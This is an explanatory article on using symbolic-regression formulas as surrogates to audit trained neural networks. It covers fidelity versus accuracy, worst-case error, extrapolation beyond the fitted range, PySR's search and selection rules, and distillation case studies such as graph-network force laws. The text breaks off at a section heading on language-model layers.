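# Symbolic regression surrogates for auditing neural networks, and their fidelity outside the fitted range

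## What a formula surrogate is and what an audit needs from it

Symbolic regression searches over mathematical expressions, structure and constants together, for ones that fit a set of data. Scientists mostly run it on measurements, but it works just as well on the inputs and outputs of a trained neural network, and produces a short formula that approximates the network. Such a formula is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to the outputs of another model and used in its place. This kind of fitting is usually called distillation. A person cannot read thousands or billions of network weights, but can differentiate a formula of twenty symbols, look for places where it divides by zero and see which variables it leaves out. This makes formulas attractive for auditing, the examination of a trained model for faults. However, an audit has to reach conclusions about the network, and the formula is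 a different function. How many of the findings about the formula also hold for the network depends on how closely the two agree, and on which inputs.

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the practice to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant wrote a routine that extracted logical rules from a simple network. Rule and tree extraction grew into a field during the 1990s. In 1995 Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by querying a network, whatever its architecture. In 2019 Alaa and van der Schaar, in *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*, used formulas instead of trees, fitting closed-form expressions to arbitrary trained models. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, fitted formulas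 to the internal parts of networks trained on physics simulations, recovering known force laws and finding a new formula for dark matter. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, packaged the procedure for use on any component of a network written with the PyTorch programming library and tried it on layers of language models.

### The network, the truth and the formula

The trained network f takes a list of numbers x and returns an output. The training data sample the true relation h, usually with noise, and nobody knows h in full. The formula g is fitted to f. In an illustration by Alaa and van der Schaar, f predicts the risk of cardiovascular disease from age x₁ and blood pressure x₂, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Here h is the way risk actually depends on age and blood pressure, and the formula is g(x) = x₁x₂(1 − x₂e^(−x₁)).

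The accuracy of f or g is its closeness to h, while the fidelity of g is its closeness to f. These are different properties, as a small example shows. Suppose the truth is h(x) = 2x and the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 10. The network f matches h exactly except at x = 7, where it returns 19.5 instead of 14. An auditor fits a formula g(x) = cx to the network's outputs by least squares and gets c = 2.1.

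| Comparison | Mean squared gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| f against h (accuracy of the network) | 2.75 | 5.5, at x = 7 |
| g against h (accuracy of the formula) | 0.35 | 1.0, at x = 10 |
| g against f (fidelity) | 2.40 | 4.8, at x = 7 |

The formula's mean squared gap from the truth is about one eighth of the network's. But the formula is nearly useless for finding the network's one fault, because at x = 7 it gives 14.7, an ordinary value. The formula is too simple to represent the fault, so the fit smooths it away. A surrogate that copied f exactly would score 2.75 on accuracy and would show the fault.

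Zhou pointed out that at any input where f and h differ, a surrogate can match only one of them, so a change that improves its accuracy there damages its fidelity. He argued from this that the field had confused two aims. Someone who wants an accurate, readable model can use a network as an intermediate step and ignore fidelity. Someone who wants to understand the network, as an auditor does, needs fidelity and should ignore accuracy. A surrogate more accurate than the network is unwelcome for this purpose because it no longer shows how the network works.

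Real cases look much like the toy one. Cranmer and colleagues trained a network to predict how much matter surrounds clumps of dark matter in a simulation, leaving out the 20% of clumps in the densest surroundings. On those clumps the network's mean error was 0.142 and the formula's was 0.0892. The mean gap between two functions cannot be smaller than the difference between their mean errors, so f and g differ there by at least 0.053 on average. They differ partly because Cranmer and colleagues refitted the formula's constants to the simulation data and not to the network's outputs. The formula's lower error is useful to a cosmologist, but somebody auditing the network through the formula would miss a good part of what the network gets wrong.

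Much current work on distillation aims for accuracy. In *Teaching the Teacher*, Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026) fit formulas to a network's outputs but judge them by how well they predict the data. They improve those predictions by training the network with a penalty on steep slopes, so that a short formula can approximate it. This is sensible if the formula is the end product, but an auditor examining a finished network cannot do it, because training with the penalty changes f.

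High fidelity also does not guarantee accuracy. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found surrogates that matched their networks closely but predicted the data worse than plain linear models trained directly on it. The surrogates reproduced most of the network's output but missed the part that made the network useful.

### Average and worst-case fidelity

One way to measure fidelity is as an expected error. Let P be a distribution of inputs. With squared error as the loss, the measure is

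average error = E[(g(x) − f(x))²], with x drawn from P.

In practice the auditor draws a sample of probes, inputs given to both network and formula, and takes the mean. *ExplainReduce* (2025) uses the average loss itself as its fidelity score, so that lower is better. Two other common scores run the other way. For numerical outputs there is R squared,

R² = 1 − Σ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ(f(xᵢ) − f̄)²,

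where f̄ is the mean of the network's outputs over the probes. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always answering f̄. For classifiers the usual score is the rate of agreement, the probability that g(x) = f(x), which is the share of inputs on which both give the same class.

Craven and Shavlik reported both their tree's agreement with the network and its accuracy. On a heart-disease data set, the tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases and with the true diagnoses on 81.8%. On a set of DNA sequences, the tree agreed with the true labels more often (87.6%) than with the network it came from (85.7%).

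All these scores depend on P, and a single reported figure doesn't show how much. In the toy example, R² is 0.95 over the eleven inputs, which most people would call a good fit, but 0.15 over inputs 6, 7 and 8 for the same two functions. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) states the common view that higher fidelity makes conclusions about the network more reliable. This is true for inputs like those in the test set, but high fidelity on the test set does not by itself make conclusions about other inputs more reliable.

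The alternative is a worst-case error over a region A of inputs:

worst-case error = sup |g(x) − f(x)| over all x in A,

where sup is the smallest number that no gap in A exceeds. If this error is ε, the mean squared error is at most ε² for every distribution of inputs inside A. Nothing similar holds in reverse. A gap of 10 that occurs on one input in ten thousand adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error, and a random sample of a thousand probes will miss it about nine times in ten.

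### The training range and the fitted range

The training range is the region of inputs covered by the network's training data, and it is fixed before the audit begins. The fitted range is the region on which the auditor fits the formula to the network's outputs. The auditor can choose this range because the network produces an output for any input. Computing the output for an invented patient takes a fraction of a second, while a real patient's outcome may take years to observe.

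Published methods fit the surrogate on different sets of inputs. Dhar and colleagues reuse the training inputs. Craven and Shavlik add synthetic inputs to the training inputs, drawing each variable's value from its own distribution in the data. Alaa and van der Schaar ignore the data's distribution and draw points uniformly from the unit cube. The error they minimise is therefore the integral of (g(x) − f(x))² over the cube, which gives regions of equal size equal weight, whether or not they contain data.

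The network f may be inaccurate outside its training range, and the formula g may not match f outside the range on which g was fitted. Either problem can occur without the other. A formula fitted on inputs well beyond the training data may accurately describe what the network computes there, even if those outputs are absurd as predictions, and this may be exactly what an auditor needs to know. A formula fitted on a narrow range may fail to match the network on other inputs, even where the network had plenty of training data.

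### What "outside the range" can mean

The phrase covers three situations, which an example with two correlated variables can distinguish. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) simulated two variables, x₁ and x₂, that are each spread evenly between 0 and 1 but tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation parameter of 0.9. When plotted, the data form a band along the diagonal of a square.

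The simplest case is an input beyond a variable's limits, such as (1.2, 1.2). Detecting it requires only the minimum and maximum of each variable. In *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, Zhu and Burer (2024) call the region within these limits the "box".

An input can also lie outside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex set that contains every data point. In two dimensions, the hull has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. The input (0.95, 0.05) is within the limits for both variables but far outside the hull. If the variables were independent, one observation in a hundred would have x₁ above 0.9 and x₂ below 0.1, but with this correlation fewer than one in a hundred million would. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a data set that records sex and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy column means the model has to make predictions for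 pregnant men.

Some combinations inside the limits are also unseen. The corner point (0.95, 0.05) is one, but such combinations can also lie inside the hull. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, study training data in which only one variable is active at a time, as when a laboratory has tested two drugs singly and never together. If the doses are plotted on two axes, all the data lie along the axes, and the hull is the triangle between them. A modest dose of both, (0.3, 0.3), is inside that triangle, so a hull check would accept it even though the data contain no direct observation of how the drugs interact.

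Auditors reach such inputs more often than they may realise, because standard ways of probing a model include shuffling one variable and sweeping it while holding the others fixed. Hooker and Mentch show that when the data lie along the diagonal of a square, the shuffled points fill the whole square. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) also warns that such points force a model to extrapolate and make explanations unreliable. The network's output for a pregnant man is still a fact about the network, but the auditor should know whether anyone will ever submit that input.

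The hull is much less useful when there are many variables. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that above about 100 dimensions a new input almost surely falls outside the hull of the data, so being outside it no longer separates risky inputs from safe ones. As one remedy, Zhu and Burer describe enlarging the hull by a chosen margin. Formula surrogates often avoid the problem, since Alaa and van der Schaar recommend theirs only for models with a small to moderate number of variables.

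### Three uses in an audit

The least demanding use of a formula is to suggest a possible flaw in the network. The cardiovascular formula, for example, has a slope in blood pressure of x₁(1 − 2x₂e^(−x₁)), which turns negative once x₂ exceeds e^(x₁)/2. At a rescaled age of 0.2, that happens at about x₂ = 0.61, and the formula's risk drops from 0.061 to 0.036 between x₂ = 0.6 and x₂ = 1. A risk of heart disease that falls as blood pressure rises is worth checking, which the auditor can do by running the same two inputs through the network. For this use, the formula has to be right about the direction of an effect only often enough to justify the queries, since a false lead takes little work to rule out. But a formula with nothing odd in it, such as 2.1x, supports no conclusion.

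To predict the network's behaviour on new inputs, the formula also needs a low average error under the distribution those inputs come from, which may not be the one that produced the reported score. Even then, a low average error over typical inputs doesn't show that the formula is accurate at an input selected for being extreme, such as the one where g is largest, which an auditor might use as a guess at where the network's output peaks. Zhu and Burer describe the same problem in optimisation, where the best point according to a learned model can lie far from the data and be a poor choice in reality.

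Certifying that a flaw is absent requires a bound on the formula's worst-case error over the whole region that the claim covers. Suppose the output of the network f must never exceed a limit T on a region A. If the formula g satisfies g(x) ≤ T − ε everywhere in A, and its worst-case error over A is at most ε, then f(x) ≤ T everywhere in A. Without the error bound, the argument fails, however small the average error is. In the toy example, suppose outputs may not exceed 2x + 2. The formula stays at least 1.0 below this limit at every input, but the network exceeds it at x = 7, where the margin would have had to cover a gap of 4.8 between the two.

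Claims about direction, such as "risk never falls as blood pressure rises", also need a bound on the difference between the slopes of f and g, because two functions can stay within ε of each other while one rises and the other falls. Over a continuous region, no finite set of probes can give a worst-case bound unless the auditor also knows something about f between the probes. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (2024) analyzes one such case. Given a limit on how fast the network's output can change, and an explanation that matches the network exactly at one input, the auditor can certify a box around that input before making any queries.

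## How symbolic regression finds formulas and trades accuracy against length

Symbolic regression searches for the formula that an auditor compares with a network, and the search settings determine which formula it selects. SymTorch and several of the studies below use PySR, an open-source program by Miles Cranmer that evolves formulas by imitating natural selection.

### Expressions as trees

PySR stores each formula as a tree. Every operator is a node with its arguments below it, and variables and constants sit at the ends of the branches. Tan and colleagues obtained the formula 0.02Δx/r³ + 0.08 from part of a graph network, a kind that works on pairs of objects, which they had trained on simulated particles with an inverse-square force. Here Δx is the horizontal separation of two particles and r is the distance between them. The power is 3 because the horizontal part of the force is 1/r²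 multiplied by Δx/r. With "inv" for one divided by its argument, the tree is:

```
            +
          /   \
         ×     0.08
       /   \
    inv     ×
     |     /  \
     ×   Δx   0.02
    / \
   ×   r
  / \
 r   r
```

The complexity of an expression is its number of nodes, which is 12 here. Users can give some operators more weight. By default, SymTorch counts each sine or exponential as 3, which makes the search less likely to use them. Equivalent formulas can differ in complexity, as x + x + x has five nodes and 3x has three.

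### The search in PySR

According to PySR's *API Reference*, a search runs 31 separate populations of 27 expressions each by default. Within each population, the program holds repeated tournaments, each time drawing 15 expressions at random and ranking them by fitness, which combines their error on the data with a penalty. The default penalty falls on expressions whose complexity is already common, so the search keeps working on both short and long formulas. The fittest expression wins with probability 0.982. If it loses, the next fittest has the same chance, and so on down the ranking.

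The program copies the winner and changes the copy. About half of the default mutations are rotations, which regroup the operations, for example turning (a × b) + c into a × (b + c). Another 29% add a node and 10% delete one. Rarer mutations swap one operator for another, replace a variable, adjust a constant or replace the whole expression with a random one. About 2.6% of the time, the program instead uses crossover, which swaps a branch of one expression with a branch of another. The new expressions replace the oldest members of the population.

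After a set number of tournaments, PySR simplifies some expressions with only a few algebraic rules and fits the constants of others with a numerical optimiser. Without this fitting, an expression with the right structure but poor constants could easily lose to one with a worse structure. The demonstration in PySR's *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data* uses data generated from 2.5382cos(x₃) + x₀² − 0.5. The expression x₀² + cos(x₃) has a mean squared error of 1.37 on these data, and multiplying the cosine by a constant, which the optimiser sets to 2.46, reduces the error to 0.25.

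At the end of each round, PySR moves some expressions between populations. It also updates its record of the best expression so far at each complexity and copies some of these back into the populations, replacing about 6% of the members by default. For the inverse-square force, Tan and colleagues ran 7,000 rounds on 5,000 examples of the network's inputs and outputs, which took about ten minutes on a laptop-class chip.

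This procedure does not guarantee the best formula. PySR's *Tuning and Workflow Tips* says that genetic algorithms "tend not to converge", and that a search can appear to settle and then find a new family of expressions. The guide's author often leaves a final run going for a week.

### The Pareto front and the choice of one formula

A search produces a list of formulas called the Pareto front. A formula is on the front if no other formula found beats it on both error and complexity. The front that Tan and colleagues published for the inverse-square force has no formulas at complexities 13, 15, 17 or 19, because none found at those complexities had a lower error than the simpler ones.

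To pick a single formula, PySR gives each one a score:

score_j = −ln(loss_j / loss_(j−1)) / (complexity_j − complexity_(j−1)).

The loss is the error on the data, and formula j − 1 is the next simpler one on the front. The score is therefore the drop in the logarithm of the loss for each node added. In the table, c stands for a constant whose value differs each time it appears, Δy is the vertical separation and m₂ is the mass of the second particle.

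| Complexity | Formula | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | cΔx/r³ + c | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | cm₂Δx/r³ + c | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | cm₂(Δx + Δy)/r³ + c | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | cm₂(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ + c | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | c(m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ + c | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

For the formula at complexity 18, ln(0.0260/0.0128) is 0.709, and dividing by the two added nodes gives 0.35. Each of those nodes cuts the loss by about 30%, while each of the next two cuts it by about 1%. PySR chose the formula at 18. (As printed, that formula has only 16 nodes. The paper seems to have dropped a constant factor, which the formulas on either side of it have and which the table restores.)

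According to PySR's documentation, the default rule also limits the choice to formulas whose loss is within 1.5 times the lowest loss on the front. Here the limit is 1.5 × 0.0125, or about 0.0188, so only the formulas at 18 and 20 qualify, and the one at 18 has a much higher score. Without the limit, the choice would have been close, with a score of 0.354 for the formula at 18 and 0.340 for the one at 16. If the loss at 16 had been 0.0255 instead of 0.0260, the formula at 16 would have had the highest score, and an auditor relying on the score alone would have concluded that this output of the network responds equally to horizontal and vertical separation.

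The cosine demonstration shows more plainly why the condition is needed. Before the search finds the exact formula, x₀² has the highest score on the front, 1.26. It omits the cosine, and its error is 14 times that of the best formula found by then. The condition excludes x₀², so PySR selects the formula with both terms. Users can also ask PySR for the highest score without the condition, or for the lowest loss, which would select the formula at 20 in the force example. Bayesian methods need no such threshold because they rank formulas by their probability given the data, but they require an explicit assumption, made in advance, about which formulas are plausible.

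### What the choice depends on

The score and the condition both use error measured only on the fitted sample. If two formulas have the same loss and complexity, PySR ranks them equally, even if one has a pole just outside the fitted range. *Disk mass predictions for binary neutron star mergers* (2025) found that the "best" formula from symbolic regression was less reliable outside its fitted range than models with more physics built in, and that most of the symbolic regression formulas gave unphysical results for stars more compact than those in the calibration data.

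Even inside the fitted range, the rule favors formulas that miss rare faults. In the earlier example, a fault affects one input in ten thousand and adds 0.01 to the mean squared error of a formula that misses it. If the formula's other errors come to 0.10, a longer formula that reproduces the fault with six extra nodes lowers the loss from 0.11 to 0.10 and scores only 0.016, so PySR would almost certainly choose the shorter formula. An auditor looking for rare faults should therefore read the whole front, including the long formulas that the rule passes over. The fault will often be missing from the sample anyway, since PySR's tuning guide suggests using about 1,000 random points from a large dataset.

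The operator set strongly affects which formulas are short. Cox, Grundler and Li (2026), in *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow*, used PySR to approximate a simulation of colliding gold nuclei. They allowed arithmetic and the second, third and fourth powers, with a limit of 20 nodes per formula. One of their selected formulas is (1.038 − 7.047/K − 0.0854/X)⁸, where K measures how stiff nuclear matter is and X how often its particles scatter. This takes 11 nodes because the square and fourth power are available as operators. With multiplication in place of the power operators, it would take 79 nodes, so the search could not have returned it. The eighth power may therefore reflect the choice of operators more than the physics of the collisions.

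Leaving out an operator can also make a good fit impossible. Cox and colleagues had much less success when they reversed the problem and predicted K from the simulation's outputs. Neural networks trained on the same task sometimes produced rippled surfaces, which a sine or cosine might have captured, but the search included neither operator. Cox and colleagues suggest two possible causes: the missing operators, or too little information about K in the outputs.

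The choice of input variables has a similar effect. Tan and colleagues gave the search the distance r as an input. If the search had needed to build r from Δx and Δy, the winning formula would have taken about 29 nodes even with a square-root operator, which is over their limit of 25. With a limit of 16, the selected formula would have been the one with equal weights for Δx and Δy. The tuning guide recommends a limit slightly above the intended length, because the search needs room to explore.

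Operator weights change the scores without changing the fit. In the cosine demonstration, adding cos(x₃) raises the complexity from 5 to 6 and has a score of 0.90. If a cosine counted as 3 instead of 1, the same addition would raise the complexity from 5 to 8 and have a score of 0.30.

The search uses random numbers, so by default two runs with identical settings can return different formulas. A PySR run is repeatable only if the user fixes the random seed, turns on deterministic mode and switches off parallel computing. Another auditor can then reproduce the formula, but a different seed might have produced a different one.

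### Variation between runs and stricter selection rules

Cox and colleagues measured this variation. On one set of simulations, the formulas from five independent runs had R² values between 0.80 and 0.99 on held-out data. The set had only 90 simulations, a quarter of them held out, so a few bad predictions could change R² a lot. But neural networks with the same shortage of data averaged an R² of 0.97 and varied little. For predictions of K, the formulas' R² varied by more than 0.1 between runs at several collision energies.

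Because of this, Cox and colleagues chose their published formulas from 25 runs and used other criteria alongside PySR's score. They rejected formulas with singularities inside the range of the data, including some that fit noticeably better. Among formulas of similar accuracy they preferred the shorter one, and where several remained they favoured those that recurred across runs. If two formulas of similar accuracy and length had visibly different surfaces, they chose the one whose surface was closer to the neural network's.

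Most of these rules suit an audit well. An ordinary neural network returns a finite output for every finite input, so a pole in the formula is always a failure of fidelity. Recurrence across runs is weaker evidence, because runs that share an operator set and a sample can all make the same mistake. A singularity check can miss poles away from the points it covers. The eighth-power formula above contains 0.0854/X, even though X in these simulations runs from about 0 to 2. With K at 300, the formula gives 0.56 at X = 1 and about ten million at X = 0.01.

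In *ASP-Assisted Symbolic Regression*, Aravanis, Chrimatopoulos and colleagues (2025) filter PySR's candidate formulas with logical rules that encode the physics of fluid flow, because a formula can fit the data accurately and still break a physical law. In an audit, though, this filter could discard the most faithful formula, since if the network breaks a law, a faithful formula must break it too.

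### Other ways of searching

In sparse regression, the user lists candidate terms, such as x, x² and sin x, and the method finds a weighted sum of a few of them instead of evolving trees. The best-known version is SINDy (Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics). It can return only sums of terms in the library, so it cannot find a term such as 1/(r + 0.036), which appears in one of Tan and colleagues' formulas, unless the user has listed it with that constant. Garmaev, Gauché and Fink (2026) note in *Complex Equation Learner* that SINDy does well if the true formula is a short sum of library terms, but gets worse if an essential term is missing and scales less well as the library grows.

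Transformers, the type of network behind language models, can be trained on large numbers of synthetic formulas paired with data to write out a formula for a new dataset directly. The formulas they can return depend on the formulas, input ranges and sampling used in training, and Garmaev and colleagues point out that their behaviour on other kinds of data is hard to control. Some methods combine transformers with evolutionary search. *GESR* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains two transformers to choose the mutations and crossover points in an evolutionary search, which cut the average search time from 176 to 117 seconds. However, the method stops working if the data have more variables than the transformers' training data.

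An equation network is a neural network whose units are operators such as multiplication or sine. Gradient descent adjusts the connections, pruning removes most of them, and the user reads a formula off the remainder. It can return any formula that fits within its fixed depth and operator set, but division causes trouble. Garmaev and colleagues explain why with the task of fitting 1/(x + a) to data from 1/x, where the correct value of a is 0. Each data point contributes to the gradient in proportion to

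a / (x(x + a)³),

which changes sign at x = 0 and at x = −a. Points on different sides of these values push a in opposite directions, and the pushes largely cancel. Their remedy is to let the network's weights take complex values during training, which gives the optimiser a way around the difficulty. Earlier equation networks restricted division so that the denominator could not change sign, and Garmaev and colleagues regard this as a serious limit, since many physical laws have poles. For an auditor the restriction may be welcome, because the network under audit has none.

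Exhaustive search tries every expression up to a given size, and its result doesn't depend on a random seed. It is the only one of these approaches that can guarantee that no better structure exists within the size limit, provided it also finds the best constants for each one. The guarantee applies only to the chosen operators and the fitted sample. The number of expressions grows extremely fast with size. With four two-argument operators and four variables or constants, there are about 82,000 trees of 7 nodes and about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ of 19 nodes, counting duplicates.

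### How often the search recovers the correct form

Researchers usually test these methods on data generated from a known formula and check whether the search recovers it. In the SymTorch experiments, Tan and colleagues tried four force laws, five ways of training the network and two internal outputs for each, and recovered the correct form in 30 of the 40 cases. They counted a formula as correct even if it had a small added constant or included only one of the two directions. The two training methods that restricted the network to as many internal outputs as the force has dimensions succeeded in all 16 cases, while the other three succeeded in 14 of 24.

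A formula can fail such a test even when the search worked, because the search fits the formula to the network and the test compares it with the true law. For a force proportional to 1/r, one of five training methods produced a network with a mean error of 15.40, while the other four had errors between 0.25 and 0.32. The search did not recover the law from either output of the network with the large error. Quite possibly that network had not learned the law, in which case a formula that matched the network could not have contained it.

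Benchmarks that report only fit and length do not show what form the formulas take. Li and colleagues compared five methods on 13 datasets, and PySR's average R² was 0.988. They compared length only on targets where every method had an R² above 0.999. On a standard set of short test formulas, their own method's results averaged 13.6 nodes, PySR's 17.3 and an older genetic program's 37.4. A near-perfect fit evidently does not determine a formula's form, or even its approximate length.

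Garmaev and colleagues call checking for an exact match brittle because software can't always tell whether two expressions are equivalent, so they measure error outside the training range instead. *The Metric Is the Message*, a comparison of neural symbolic regression methods, found that the methods' ranking depends on the measure used. A single recovery rate is therefore a poor guide for an auditor choosing a method.

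The search may also find the correct formula but not select it. Tan and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the arithmetic of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For addition, multiplication and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, the correct formula was on the front, but PySR's selection rule chose a different formula each time. They take this to mean that the model mostly gets these tasks right but makes some systematic errors.

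The formula selected for multiplying two three-digit numbers, x₀ and x₁, was

x₁(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)).

For nearly every x₀, the added fraction is smaller than 1 and hardly matters. But its denominator is very close to zero at x₀ = 132, 223, 842 and 933, where the fraction, with the constants as printed, is in the hundreds or higher. Either the model's answers were badly wrong for those numbers, or the fitted sample didn't include them and the spikes are an accident of the search. An auditor could find out which by giving the model those multiplications.

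## How a formula is distilled from a network, and how well it matches inside the fitted range

To fit a formula to a network with symbolic regression, the auditor has to choose which part of the network to fit, on which inputs and with which variables. These choices can affect the match as much as the search settings do. Fitting a network is easier than fitting measurements in one respect, because a trained network normally returns the same output for the same input. The data therefore contain no noise, and any error left after the fit is a real difference between the formula and the network.

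### The steps of the procedure

An auditor can distill an entire small network into one formula. Tan and colleagues did this with a network that predicts the temperature at position x and time t in one-dimensional heat flow. They trained it on ten data points, with penalties for breaking the heat equation, and then ran it on 5,000 random points covering the full range of x and t. From these outputs, PySR produced the formula sin(3.144x)e^(−1.981t), which has a complexity of 13. The exact solution is sin(πx)e^(−1.974t), so both constants are correct to within half a percent.

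A network with many inputs is usually too much for one search, so the auditor fits its components separately. Cranmer and colleagues give the example of an output that is a function *a* of a sum, where each term of the sum is a function *b* of one object's properties. If finding *a* or *b* alone requires searching a billion formulas, finding both at once requires searching 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ combinations, while finding them separately requires searching only 2 × 10⁹ formulas. Separate searches are possible when the network has this structure, because it computes every term of the sum on the way to its output. When Cranmer and colleagues ran a search directly on simulated data for six particles, it produced a formula that fit poorly and made no physical sense.

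SymTorch records a component's inputs and outputs with hooks, which are functions that PyTorch runs whenever data pass through the component. The auditor runs the network on a dataset, and PySR then fits one formula to each of the component's outputs. The component's inputs come from earlier layers, so the auditor controls them only through the choice of dataset. The fitted range consists of the values the earlier layers produce on that dataset.

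Many components still have too many variables for a search. Sometimes the user can combine variables by hand, as Tan and colleagues did when they supplied the distance r. In other cases the network narrows the choice of variables. *FEAT-KD* (Fong and Motani, 2025) distills TabNet, a network for tabular data that selects a few columns at each internal step. It fits a short formula to each step, using only the columns selected there, and combines the formulas by linear regression on the true targets. The regression makes the result more accurate, but an auditor would regress on TabNet's outputs instead.

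The search and selection then run as on any other data, except that the formula that best fits a component may not give the best final output. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) distills models of how a system changes over time into formulas and searches those formulas for failures. In one test, the formula with the lowest error in the rate of change had a complexity of 30, but a formula of complexity 23 followed the system's recorded trajectories more closely. *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (2026), which fits formulas to the layers of networks for chemistry and materials, similarly reports that extra capacity can bring the formulas closer to the layers without improving predictions on unseen data. Both works compare the formulas' output with real data, whereas an auditor should compare it with the network's final output.

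Finally, the user can replace the component with the formula and run the rest of the network as before. The change in the network's output then measures how much the formula's errors matter. The user can also retrain the surrounding layers to compensate for those errors, as Tan and colleagues did in an experiment on the Lorenz equations, a simple chaotic system. But retraining produces a new model, so an auditor should measure the change in output before retraining.

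### Force laws from graph networks

The graph networks in these experiments predict the acceleration of each particle in a small group. Within each network, an edge model takes the data for two particles and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages for each particle, and a node model turns the sum into that particle's acceleration.

Forces add up in the same way, and Cranmer and colleagues use this to argue that the messages should contain the forces. Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, and ignore mass. Let e₁ and e₂ be two messages to the same particle, f₁ and f₂ the corresponding forces, and φ the node model. With one neighbour present at a time, φ(e₁) = f₁ and φ(e₂) = f₂. With both present, φ(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂. So

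φ(e₁ + e₂) = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂),

which makes φ linear. If a message has as many numbers as the force has dimensions, and φ is invertible, then e = φ⁻¹(f), and every message is a linear transformation of the true force. If a message has 100 numbers and the force has two dimensions, φ ignores at least 98 directions, and the messages can contain anything in those directions without affecting the predictions.

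In the four-particle simulations, every particle receives exactly three messages. The edge model can therefore add a constant to every message, as long as the node model subtracts three times that constant from the sum. This probably explains the 0.08 in the inverse-square formula 0.02Δx/r³ + 0.08.

Tan and colleagues found the correct form in 30 of 40 attempts, but the success rate varied across five kinds of network. The standard network has messages of 100 numbers, and the bottleneck network has messages of two, the dimension of the simulation. The L1 network has messages of 100 numbers and a penalty on their size. The KL network adds noise to its messages during training and has a penalty that pushes them towards a standard bell curve. The pruning network switches off the numbers that vary least until two remain. Each kind supplied eight formulas, one for each of the two most important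 numbers in its messages under each of the four forces. The table shows the mean absolute error of each kind's predicted accelerations and how many of its formulas had the correct form.

| Network | Charge error | 1/r error | 1/r² error | Spring error | Correct forms, of 8 | Correct with no caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.20 | 0.26 | 24.07 | 0.24 | 4 | 1 |
| Bottleneck | 19.12 | 0.25 | 25.25 | 0.16 | 8 | 6 |
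| L1 | 18.06 | 0.32 | 21.67 | 0.20 | 6 | 3 |
| KL | 39.80 | 15.40 | 57.80 | 7.29 | 4 | 0 |
| Pruning | 19.40 | 0.28 | 23.77 | 0.23 | 8 | 6 |

The standard network predicts about as well as the bottleneck network on three of the four forces, but yields the correct form half as often. The difference was larger in the original experiments, which covered two and three dimensions. Cranmer and colleagues recovered the law in all eight cases from bottleneck networks and in none from standard ones. Linear combinations of the true forces explained the messages with an R² of at least 0.947 for the bottleneck networks and at most 0.036 for the standard ones. A network that predicts well may therefore not have components that yield a simple formula.

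Even a network that predicts badly can have messages of the correct form. The KL network's mean error on springs was 7.29, about the same as the standard deviation of the accelerations (7.5), so its predictions were close to useless. Yet both of its messages had the correct form. The noise in its messages may have spoiled the predictions, or the fault may lie in the node model. In either case, an auditor who distilled only the edge model would have seen a correct spring law and no sign that the network predicted badly.

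The last column lists the caveats, which are added constants and missing directions. A missing direction is harmless if the other message contains it, as in all four of the KL network's successes. The omission is more serious in the standard network's spring results, where both formulas contain the vertical separation but neither contains the horizontal. The network predicts accelerations in both directions, so the horizontal force must be among the other 98 numbers. An auditor who read only the two formulas would wrongly conclude that the network ignores horizontal separation.

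Formulas with the "correct form" also vary widely in fidelity. Among the formulas that Cranmer and colleagues list for one inverse-square network, −142m₂Δy/r³ has a mean absolute error of 160, and a longer one that includes both directions has an error of 18. Both would count as correct by the table's standard. The inverse-square formula that PySR selected at complexity 18 has a loss of 0.0128, compared with 0.0888 for a constant. If the loss is mean squared error, PySR's default, R² is about 0.86, so the formula has the right form but misses about 14% of the variation in the message.

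What a component's formula means also depends on the rest of the network. The gravity-like forces in these simulations are proportional to the masses of both particles, but the formulas for 1/r and 1/r² leave out the mass of the particle receiving the message. Tan and colleagues point out that the edge model could be computing accelerations instead of forces, with the node model passing on their total, which would give the same predictions. An auditor who saw only the formula might report that the network ignores one of the masses, when the edge model may have already divided by it.

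The networks that distilled best had features that their designers chose before training to aid distillation. Alford, Gu and colleagues take this approach furthest in *Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (2026). They trained a network on 113,543 simulations of three-planet systems to predict how long each system lasts before two planets come too close. The network's first stage computes a few features from a short simulation, each combining only two orbital quantities, and its second stage predicts the time from those features. They then used PySR to distill the second stage into equations, which came close to the network's accuracy and did better than a search run without the network.

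One of the simplest equations predicts earlier instability if the innermost planet is heavier, but Alford and colleagues see no clear reason why that planet should matter more than the others. They suspect that the limit of two quantities per feature is responsible. The equations also predict times that are too long for unstable systems and too short for stable ones. Having an explicit equation let them trace this bias mainly to a single term. However, they measured the bias against the simulations, so an auditor would still need to check whether the network has it too. They also distilled only the predicted time, not the network's estimate of its uncertainty.

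### Replacing the layers of a language model

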